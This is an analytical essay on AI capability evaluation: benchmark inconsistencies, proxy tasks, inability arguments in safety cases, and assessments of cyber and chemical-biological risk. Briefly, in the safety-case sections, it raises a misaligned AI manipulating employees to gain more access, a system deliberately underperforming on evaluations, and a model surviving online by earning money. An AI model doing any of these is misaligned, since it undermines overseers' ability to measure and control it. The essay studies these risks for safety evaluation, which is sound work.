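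Faulty questions inflate the rate at which models appear to fail easy items. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes cleaning simple benchmarks by removing wrong labels and ambiguous questions and manually checking every remaining error. On one benchmark, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, so most of the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark. But almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

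Items that are easy for people can also be hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers puzzles that require finding words that obey spelling rules. More than 80 per cent of human solvers found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92 per cent of the time, although all three words are clearly in their vocabulary. Puzzle difficulty correlated more strongly between models (0.457 on average) than between any model and people. The two comparisons used different units, so the gap is only suggestive. If it holds, other models' results would predict a new model's failures on these puzzles better than human ratings would.

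Models can also find items easy that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an openly available model, solved 46.8 per cent of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct and 17.8 per cent of those where all three were wrong, so human difficulty was a fair guide to its results. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong. The researchers read through these puzzles and could not find a single cause. An evaluator who thinks of such items as "hard" will overestimate how much passing them implies about a model's other capabilities.

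*KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' errors with official nationwide error rates from South Korea's university entrance exam. Giving models more computation when answering changed which items they solved as well as how many. It let them solve many of the items that students found hardest, but the study also reports overthinking and cases where more computation made results worse. The order of difficulty can therefore differ between two settings of the same model, and a model that solves a hard item with long reasoning may still fail an easy one when it answers quickly.

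### Failures in 2026

Some recent AI failures are on tasks that people do in seconds. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds. A solver might have to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it, count the closed loops in a knot of string, or count the patches of fabric that match a template. No single description of the picture is enough to solve the puzzle, so the solver has to keep looking back at it.

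Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 10.6 per cent overall and zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle. Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time, scored 3.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle at its highest setting as with no reasoning, but its score rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent.

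Claude Fable 5 succeeds at advanced programming but does badly at following a rope, though tracing a rope may demand an ability that programming tests don't measure. Within the benchmark, GPT-5.5 did best at finding copies of a dot pattern, with three right out of five, even though this was among the tasks on which people made the most mistakes. No model got any of the loop puzzles right, while people made no mistakes on them. Five puzzles of each kind are too few to establish an order of difficulty, but these results give no sign that the human order applies to models.

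When Claude Fable 5 could write and run its own image-processing code, it solved 43 of the 85 puzzles instead of three. It still solved none of the loops, and it took about 14 minutes per puzzle. A user who lets the model run code would therefore see far fewer failures than the unaided model produced.

ActiveVision's designers looked for tasks that defeat models, so the benchmark does not show how common such tasks are. Its July scores are also weak evidence about later models, as a set of logic puzzles illustrates. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with its own small specialised network. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 very hard sudokus, 200 "snowflake" sudokus laid out on hexagons, and 200 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. None solved any of the puzzles. In October, newer models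 attempted 50 puzzles of each kind.

| | Very hard sudokus | Snowflake sudokus | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, April 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The snowflake puzzles came from different versions of the generator, so the scores in that column are not directly comparable. The October versions excluded any puzzle that could be solved with the two simplest rules, while the April set included some with extra clues, so scores probably did not rise because the puzzles got easier. It is still surprising that every model went from exactly zero to nearly perfect in six months. Different limits on time or answer length could explain part of the rise.

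Those limits still affected scores in October. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of its 50 sudokus, and provider errors ended 6 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 11 by GPT-6.1 Sol. Excluding these attempts raises the three scores to 75, 77 and 56 per cent. A user who needs an answer should count them as failures, but they don't show whether the model could have solved the puzzles.

The mazes give a clearer example of failure on an easier task. The model had to copy out the grid with the path marked, as 30 rows of 30 characters. Each of the October models produced between 16 and 18 malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 sudokus chosen for their long chains of deduction, yet it failed to write 30 rows of the right length about a third of the time.

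### Lucky passes and remembered answers

A model that passes a hard item but fails easier ones is sometimes just a weak model that made a lucky guess. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions on 11 topics from the American medical licensing examination. They kept 645 items that seemed to measure one ability per topic and checked how well each model's results fitted the 2PL model. When a weak model had passed three or more items that fewer than a fifth of all models could answer, its results mostly fell below the usual cut-off for a poor fit. This is partly true by construction, because the fit statistic penalises passes that are improbable under the 2PL model. But it does show that such passes occur in real results, and that they can usually be detected from the model's other answers.

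Guessing explains the reversals of weak models much better than those of strong ones. The researchers divided the items into five tiers by estimated difficulty. Eight of the 15 highest-ranked models did no better on the easiest tier than on the next, with gaps of up to 9.6 points. OpenAI's Codex Mini, ranked third, passed 88.5 per cent of the easiest tier and 98.1 per cent of the next, and a model that passes 98 per cent of a tier is not guessing its way through it. If the easiest tier had only 26 items, Codex Mini would have failed three of them, so a few slips or odd questions could produce its whole reversal.

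A small programming model based on CodeLlama had the oddest results. It passed 9.6 per cent of the easy items and 13.7 per cent of the medium ones, both below the 25 per cent expected from random choice among four options. The scoring program marked any reply without a single clear letter as wrong, so many of this model's failures were probably unusable replies. Luo, Wu and colleagues suggest that such models respond to the surface format of a question instead of its difficulty, but they leave the cause open.

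A model can also pass items by defaulting to a safe answer. In ActiveVision's tasks on spotting differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest settings missed every real difference and never reported a false one, because it answered "none" nearly every time. It would have scored highly on a test made up mostly of identical panels. Guessing from the wording, however, helped little in ActiveVision as a whole. GPT-5.5 got 2 of the 85 puzzles right with the picture removed.

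If a model passes a hard item by remembering the answer, as with the software repairs that models could reproduce from their training data, the pass implies nothing about easier items, just as with a lucky guess. But memory cannot be the main cause of the inconsistencies in ConsisEval, because the hard questions were new and any leaked easy questions would have made the models look more consistent. In *KCSAT-ML*, models did no better on examination items published before their training data ended than on items published afterwards. This is evidence against simple recall, though the study acknowledges that models may have memorised worked solutions in less obvious ways.

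### Slips and misread questions

Asking again will usually correct a random error, but random errors accumulate over a long task, as with the 300-line ledger. In the mazes, an error in 1.4 per cent of rows would make about a third of the grids wrong if the errors were independent.

Repeated testing can help distinguish random slips from failures that recur on particular items. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success on ten similar versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0 to 88.0 per cent, and that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1 to 40.0 per cent. If every failure were an independent slip, the stricter scores would have been about 66 and 16 per cent. Both models did much better, so their failures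 must be concentrated on particular instructions. Slips probably cause some of the failures, but some instructions are reliably hard for a model that follows most others of the same kind.

Yang and colleagues found the same thing in mathematics. In some pairs, GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one over repeated attempts. In one of the easy questions it failed, GPT-4 reached the right answer but then added an unnecessary step because the question contained irrelevant information. In others, it used Thursday's dancing time instead of Tuesday's, or calculated the cost of tickets instead of the cost of travel. It also miscounted days by one and made a mistake solving an equation.

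The unnecessary step suggests that solving a hard question may not require everything needed to solve an easier one. The steps of the easy solution may well be a subset of the steps of the hard one, but solving the easy question also involves noticing that some of the information is irrelevant and stopping in time. A hard question that uses all its information does not require this. The "easy" question is therefore harder in one respect, so the two cannot be put in a strict order of difficulty.

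*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant information to problems from a graduate economics examination lowered models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 21.4 points when the analysis excluded problems that a model solved less than half the time without the added information. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since a model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Accuracy fell most on problems that the models themselves had rated as easy.

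Those ratings picked out the very hardest problems, but below that level they barely tracked the models' own success. Asking a model whether a task is easy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on it. Our accountant's ledger probably contains subtotals, crossed-out entries and notes in the margin, and a model that adds a clean column perfectly might still count a subtotal twice. She would do better to test the model on her own old ledgers than on neatly typed sums.

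### Hard answers without the easier skill

In the windows problem, a model could reach the right answer without working out the number of bedrooms. It might multiply 2, 3 and 2 because problems worded like this are usually solved by multiplying all the numbers. People would still say the hard question contains the easy one, but the model would have skipped the step the two questions share. It is difficult to tell which route a large language model took, because nobody knows all the intermediate quantities it computes.

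*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, October 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task whose parts are all known. Four weights land in five slots on a board. The lower task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper task is to predict what kind of board will come next, which depends on the total in the first slot and on a switch that earlier boards have turned on or off. Doing the upper task properly requires knowing something about slot totals, so we might expect a network trained on that task to have learned to add.

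Tsiokos trained small networks on the upper task alone, then used probes to read the totals from their internal activity. The probes recovered the first slot's total on 97 to 98 per cent of boards, but the totals for the other four slots on only 5 to 10 per cent, down from 24 to 37 per cent before training. In a second version of the task, where any slot might matter, they recovered all five totals on 88 to 95 per cent of boards. The networks apparently learned only as much of the lower task as the upper one required and lost the rest.

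They had also learned the first slot imperfectly. In a related experiment, three networks trained only on the upper task misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. Nearly all of these boards had a first-slot total close to one of the two cut-offs that determine the prediction. The average error in the upper task was tiny, so an ordinary test score would have hidden these failures.

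Tsiokos also trained networks to report all five totals as a separate output. They got every total right on about 80 per cent of boards. But on hundreds of boards, a network's prediction fit the wrong category even though its reported total fit the right one. Feeding the reported totals into the prediction cut these errors by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Before that change, the network answered the easy and hard questions in partly separate ways, so success on one was weak evidence about the other.

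Further training can destroy the easier skill. Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly and trained them on the upper task alone. After one training step, the networks in three runs got all the totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 boards. Networks that were still trained on addition alongside the upper task kept nearly all of their accuracy.

These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and the experiments cover one family of tasks with three runs per condition. A probe also shows only what an observer can decode from a network, which may differ from what the network can do. Large language models are trained on arithmetic in many forms, so they are much less likely to lose it altogether. The experiments show that a network can solve a harder task without the prerequisite skill, and that the results can be uneven, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

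In ConsisEval, Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama3-8B on 2,500 school arithmetic problems, varying the shares of easy and hard ones. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80 per cent hard and 20 per cent easy did better than hard problems alone. Training on hard problems evidently taught the models most, but not all, of what they needed for easy ones. An accountant who uses a model therefore has good reason to retest it on her old ledgers when the developer releases a new version with more training on advanced mathematics.

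## Does failure on easier tasks rule out success on harder ones?

When a model fails a proxy task, safety teams infer that it would also fail the dangerous task the proxy stands in for. This inference may be wrong, because models sometimes solve a hard problem and fail an easier one, as the previous section described.

### The inability argument

A developer can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe an "inability argument", which claims that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. They compare it to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The argument has six premises:

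- A red team, whose job is to look for ways of causing harm with the system, has identified the strategies that users or the system itself could pursue.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, for example on demonstrations by people.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
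- The system will still fail the proxy tasks if it learns, or if somebody modifies it, while it is in use.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the system would be.

Only the third premise reports a test result, and evaluators have to argue for the others. If the six premises are independent and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74 per cent. Without independence, that chance could be as low as 70 per cent. Arguing that a system has a capability is much simpler, because evaluators can demonstrate it.

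Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out a version for cyberattacks. They begin with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the system helps a technical non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. Evaluators would give the same challenges to people at each skill level to learn what score an apprentice gets. The non-expert and the system together fail the proxy when they score below the apprentice's level, even if they solve some of the challenges.

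Under this template, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, but not all of them, because a system that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning also rules out success on harder tasks based on failure on easier ones. It needs its own support, because a system that often makes mistakes might still be valuable to an expert who can spot them, even if it is useless to a beginner who can't.

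### Testing the whole task or one part of it

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to argue that an AI system could not manipulate a company's employees into giving it more access. The direct argument is that the system fails to manipulate people in realistic simulations. The indirect argument is that it lacks a skill that manipulation is thought to require, such as planning, understanding what other people believe and want, or knowing its own situation.

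Direct arguments can require a lot of testing. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a suitable standard, 99 per cent confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts at each task with no successes, and realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Ten failures in a row would leave open a success rate of up to 26 per cent, even at the more usual 95 per cent confidence.

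Indirect arguments take less work because evaluators can use existing tests of planning or of understanding other people. Dassanayake and colleagues consider these arguments weaker because they also assume that the list of required skills covers every way the system might succeed. A system that plans badly but understands people very well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. If so, planning would be necessary only for longer campaigns, and a low planning score would not rule out manipulation in general. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to show that the system has no combination of skills that could be enough for manipulation.

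A direct argument also needs an assumption about difficulty, that a system able to succeed in the real setting could succeed in the simulation. But volunteers who know they are in a study of manipulation may be more suspicious than employees at work on an ordinary day. If so, the simulation is harder than the real task, and failure in it is weak evidence that the system would fail in the real setting.

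### Why a correlation is not enough

Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. They consider a set of proxies adequate only if a score below the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. The second condition is much stronger than the first. The invented figures below show results for two proxies, each taken by 100 models whose ability at the real task we assume we know.

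| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the proxy and the real task | 50 | 10 |
| Pass only the proxy | 0 | 80 |
| Pass only the real task | 5 | 0 |
| Fail both | 45 | 10 |
| Correlation between the two results | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Can do the real task, among models that fail the proxy | 5 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

Proxy A correlates very highly with the real task, yet one in ten of the models that fail it are dangerous because they can do the real task. Proxy B has almost no correlation with the real task, but only because it and the real task differ so much in difficulty. None of the models that fail B can do the real task. An evaluator who chose the proxy with the higher correlation would choose A, although B is better for ruling out the capability.

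Proxy B has a different weakness: it clears only ten models. The easier a proxy is, the more plausible it is that anyone able to do the real task could also do the proxy, but the sooner models will pass it as they improve. Passing a necessary proxy doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use that proxy to show that the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling to more capable systems, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

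Nobody could compile this table for a real weapon or a real attack on infrastructure, because proxies exist to avoid testing those things. Evaluators can instead calculate how well one proxy predicts another, or a milder version of the danger. Even if there were no exceptions among the ten models that failed Proxy B, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent. The scores might also rise together only because bigger models are better at most things, and training a model specifically for the dangerous task could break that link.

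An evaluator has to analyse the harder task to show that success on it requires the ability a proxy tests. In the first section's example, finding a planted flaw in a short program was the proxy for finding an unknown flaw in a web browser. A model that reads code badly would fail the proxy, but it might still find a browser flaw by running existing testing software and recognising when the browser crashes, which doesn't require reading code. To rule out success, the evaluator has to show that the model fails either a step that every method includes or a separate proxy for each method.

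Engineers can draw the routes as an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attacker has a choice. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of cyberattack scenarios from the AI evaluation company Irregular, uses such trees to record what each step requires and which steps depend on others. A step shared by every route in the tree is necessary, provided that the tree is complete. The tree will omit any route that nobody thought of, so the inability argument also needs the premise about the red team's skill.

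A plausible proxy can easily turn out not to be necessary for the harder task. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the harder task is surviving on the internet by earning money, and the proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that can't open an account might earn money elsewhere or persuade a person to open one. Commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to choose a poor proxy. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks on which the system does badly, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

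### Help, effort and later improvement

Even if every route includes a particular step, the model may not have to do it, because a user could do it or buy software that does. For example, a model that gets stuck on a password form fails an automated test, but a person working with it would fill in the form and let it continue. Goemans and colleagues therefore distinguish tests of the model alone from experiments in which people work with it. They consider both necessary, because a skilled attacker could also build an automated agent around the model that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with it.

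Tools can change the result as much as people can. In the picture puzzles of the previous section, Claude Fable 5 went from 3 correct answers to 43 once it could run its own image-processing code. Ruling out a capability based on the first score would have been correct only for the model without tools, and people use it with tools.

Evaluators who want to rule out a capability therefore have to put serious effort into elicitation, and how much depends on the attacker they have in mind. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. They acknowledge that a government might still do better, for instance by training on a private collection of software flaws.

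Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available check. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the system when it succeeds, is weaker evidence of inability because the system may never succeed by chance and so never be rewarded. Failure after fine-tuning on demonstrations can also mislead, because there may be too few demonstrations or the system may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators didn't use. A system might also underperform deliberately, and evaluators have no fully reliable way to rule this out.

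Sometimes a model fails a task only because its token budget is too small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on each of its shorter cyber tasks, so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit. Without the limit, it passed the sixth on every attempt too. Any failures on that task therefore happened because the model ran out of tokens, and an attacker could buy more.

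A sound rule-out can also expire. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case with a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The size of the buffer depends on a forecast, and such forecasts have changed quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. These rates describe successive models, so they overstate what a year adds to any one model, but a buffer based on the earlier estimate could still have been much too small.

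Clymer and colleagues also want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning the gap in difficulty between the hardest version of a task that the system can do and the dangerous task. The margin is convincing for a system as weak as GPT-2, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger system, the margin is only as reliable as the difficulty scale, and a scale based on how long humans take can rank tasks in the wrong order for a model.

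### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The claim that a model must succeed on easier tasks to succeed on harder ones is easiest to defend when the easier tasks are steps of the harder one and each step uses the previous step's output. A model that fails any step then can't complete the whole task, just as an invalid entry in MLE-bench can't earn a medal.

AISI has built a test that resembles a chain, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview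 completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

These totals give some idea of how much the steps depend on one another. If the steps were unrelated and Mythos Preview had a 69 per cent chance of passing each, it would average 22 steps but complete all 32 only about once in 160,000 attempts. Three completions in ten are strong evidence that successes cluster within attempts. If the steps were equally hard and each required passing the one before, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of passing each step it reached would complete all 32 in 30 per cent of attempts and average about 18 steps. With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between that average and the observed 22.

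A strict chain is one possible explanation. Another is that some attempts may start with a good plan that makes every later step more likely to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as an attack chain grouped into nine milestones, which suggests that later groups build on earlier ones. But within a group, a model might be able to reorder some steps or skip one. AISI's two posts report averages and full completions, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A list of the steps completed in each attempt would help, because completing a later step without an earlier one would prove that the earlier step wasn't necessary.

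A step's position in a chain also doesn't show how hard the step is. Even a trivial last step would have the lowest pass rate, because the fewest attempts reach it. If the steps of a strict chain were treated as separate items, the test's design would make them form a perfect cumulative scale, with a scalability coefficient H of 1, regardless of which abilities they measure.

AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", shows how a failure can mislead. Mythos Preview failed to complete this simulation of an industrial control system in April. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come first. The failure showed only that this version of the model couldn't complete the simulation unaided within its budget, not whether it could attack the industrial equipment if a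 person got it past those first systems. Even that limited conclusion applied only to the version tested in April, since the newer version completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts in May.

Tests of separate skills had shown little of the difference between Mythos Preview and its rivals. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview passed more than 85 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as other leading models. Irregular likewise finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. A model that fails a necessary part of a task can't do the whole task. But once leading models pass all the parts, evaluators can rule out success on the whole task only by testing it directly.

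AISI points out that its simulations are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This limits what a success shows about well-defended networks, but it makes the simulations useful for ruling out capabilities. If a model can't take over an undefended network, it is unlikely to take over a similar one with defenders. However, real attackers have advantages that the simulations leave out, such as choosing the weakest of a thousand companies or stepping in when the model gets stuck.

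### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 concerns whether it could replace the very specialised expertise needed to develop novel ones. Releasing a model on the basis that it is below CB-2 requires an argument that it lacks this capability, while treating CB-1 as reached requires no such argument.

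Anthropic treated the model underlying Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2, according to *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either.

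A model can be below CB-2 and still give significant help because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that Anthropic reworded the definition in 2026. The old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from beginning to end. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If "from beginning to end" means every stage, a model that fails at one essential stage is below the threshold, so it is valid to infer this indirectly from one missing skill. But a team with its own specialist for that stage might still get dangerous help with the rest.

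According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), most of the evidence behind the September judgement is expert judgement. Specialists and non-specialists tried to get useful help from the model, but it failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with appropriate confidence. The rest of the evidence includes automated proxy tests, such as analysing and designing RNA sequences. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2.

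Unlike a fixed proxy test, a specialist can follow up a promising answer, correct a small mistake and carry on, or notice that the model has found an unexpected route. Expert assessment is also more direct, since people use the model to attempt something like the planning stage of the real task.

The small number of experts is a serious weakness. The reviewers say that fewer than ten may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one expert in four would find a way of getting dangerous help from the model, a group of three would miss it 42 per cent of the time, and a group of ten 6 per cent. The grading is also subjective and slow to repeat for each new model. Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it gave outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

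Anthropic can also compare models, but a model with lower overall scores still needs its own tests in any dangerous area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Opus 5 could still have a dangerous capability that Fable 5 lacks, because the reversals in BIG-Bench Hard showed that two models may not keep the same order on every task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), writes that Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many practical tasks but falls short in cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This makes Opus 5 safer than its general scores suggest, but different training could make a model more dangerous than its scores suggest.

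The automated RNA test has an elicitation problem that would be fairly easy to fix. People taking it could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. They ask Anthropic to give the model a larger budget, publish how its score changes as the budget grows, or justify the current limit. The failure would be much better evidence of inability if the score levelled off well below the experts' score. If the score were still rising at a million tokens, the failure would mostly be due to the limited budget.

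## Predicting new items from what they demand

To argue that a model that fails a proxy task would also fail a dangerous one, a safety team has to work out which abilities the dangerous task requires. The same analysis can help predict performance on ordinary items. An item's demand profile lists how much of each ability the item requires. If evaluators know this profile and how much of each ability a model has, they can compare the two before any model has attempted the item.

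### Pairs of items with no order

When only one ability matters, an evaluator can rank any two items. When several matter, one item is harder than another only if it demands at least as much of every ability and more of at least one. This is a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. An accountant's ledger demands more sustained attention than a short theorem, but the theorem demands more mathematical knowledge, so neither is harder than the other.

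As the number of abilities grows, most pairs of items become impossible to rank. If the demands for different abilities were independent and never tied, an evaluator could rank half of all pairs when there were two abilities, one in eight when there were four, and about one in 131,000 when there were 18. Real demands often rise together, so more pairs than this can be ranked.

For ranked pairs, both the hard-to-easy and the rule-out inference hold in the sense of invariant item ordering. If greater demand never raises the chance of passing, every model is at least as likely to pass the less demanding item, whichever abilities it lacks. For unranked pairs, the evaluator has to know which ability the model lacks. A model that keeps failing an item that demands level 4 in both reasoning and chemistry should do no better on one that demands level 5 in both. But it might pass an item that demands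 level 4 reasoning and no chemistry, because it may lack only the chemistry.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Psychometricians call abilities compensatory if a surplus of one can offset a shortage of another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice, where a clear voice makes up for a blurred picture. Other abilities are non-compensatory. Someone who can't read Swahili can't answer an arithmetic question written in it, however good she is at arithmetic.

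The first section's example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), depends on this distinction. For an item that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the gaps between ability and demand are 1, −2, 3 and 2. Applying Rasch's formula to each gap separately gives chances of success of 73, 12, 95 and 88 per cent, and the prediction for the whole item depends on how we combine them. The table also includes the item that demands (0, 1, 3, 1), for which every gap is 1.

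| Rule for combining the abilities | Item (0, 4, 1, 0) | Item (0, 1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest of the four chances | 12% | 73% |
| Multiply the four chances | 7% | 29% |
| Take their geometric mean | 52% | 73% |
| Take their ordinary average | 67% | 73% |
| Add the four gaps, then apply the formula once | 98% | 98% |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail the first item despite its surplus on the third ability. This prediction requires one of the first two rules. But multiplying treats every ability as a separate chance to fail, including the first, which neither item needs. A sensible version of this rule would leave out abilities that an item doesn't demand.

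The last rule is fully compensatory, so only an item's total demand matters. Both items have a total of 5 and get the same prediction. Each item has a single difficulty under this rule, and an evaluator can again rank any pair. This also holds if some abilities count for more than others, provided that the weights are the same for every item and model. A single scale can therefore work even when items draw on many abilities, but it fails when a surplus in one ability can't offset a shortage in another, or when the weights vary across items or models.

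### How ADeLe rates items

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is the most developed attempt to predict results from demand profiles. Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The figures below come from the preprint.

The method rates every item on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The remaining two cover features that can make any item harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or websites, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

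Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three example items for every level. Zhou and colleagues wanted a level 3 in chemistry to be comparable to a level 3 in logic. Their rule of thumb was that about one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5.

These rates guided the writing of the scales, but nobody measured them. In a well-known false-belief puzzle that the paper uses as an example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The paper suggests that predicting where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 could do this, yet most school-age children can. The levels are therefore better read as expert judgements than as human pass rates.

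GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated each item on each scale with a whole number from 0 to 5, after receiving the scale's description and examples and reasoning step by step. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and met to settle their larger disagreements. Before the meeting, their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings after the meeting averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural science.

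That index is lenient. It compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have, and its standard formula gives a score of 0.83 to two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale. Yet under Rasch's formula, an error of one level can change a predicted chance of success from 50 to 73 per cent. The people who checked the ratings also wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

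Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to items from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks such as law-school admission questions, chemical reactions, medical calculations and Olympiad mathematics. They began with 21,996 items and removed more than a quarter, either because GPT-4o flagged the answer as wrong or the question as subjective or unclear, or because two language models graded GPT-4o's answer differently. The remaining 16,108 items are cleaner than users' real questions, which probably makes the results easier to predict.

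The ratings show that some benchmarks test more than their names suggest. A set of Chinese civil-service questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model may fail it without being bad at logic. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty in that area, so they can't show the level at which a model starts to fail. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a 2026 summary of the work, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another because the tests make different demands.

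### Turning results into an ability profile

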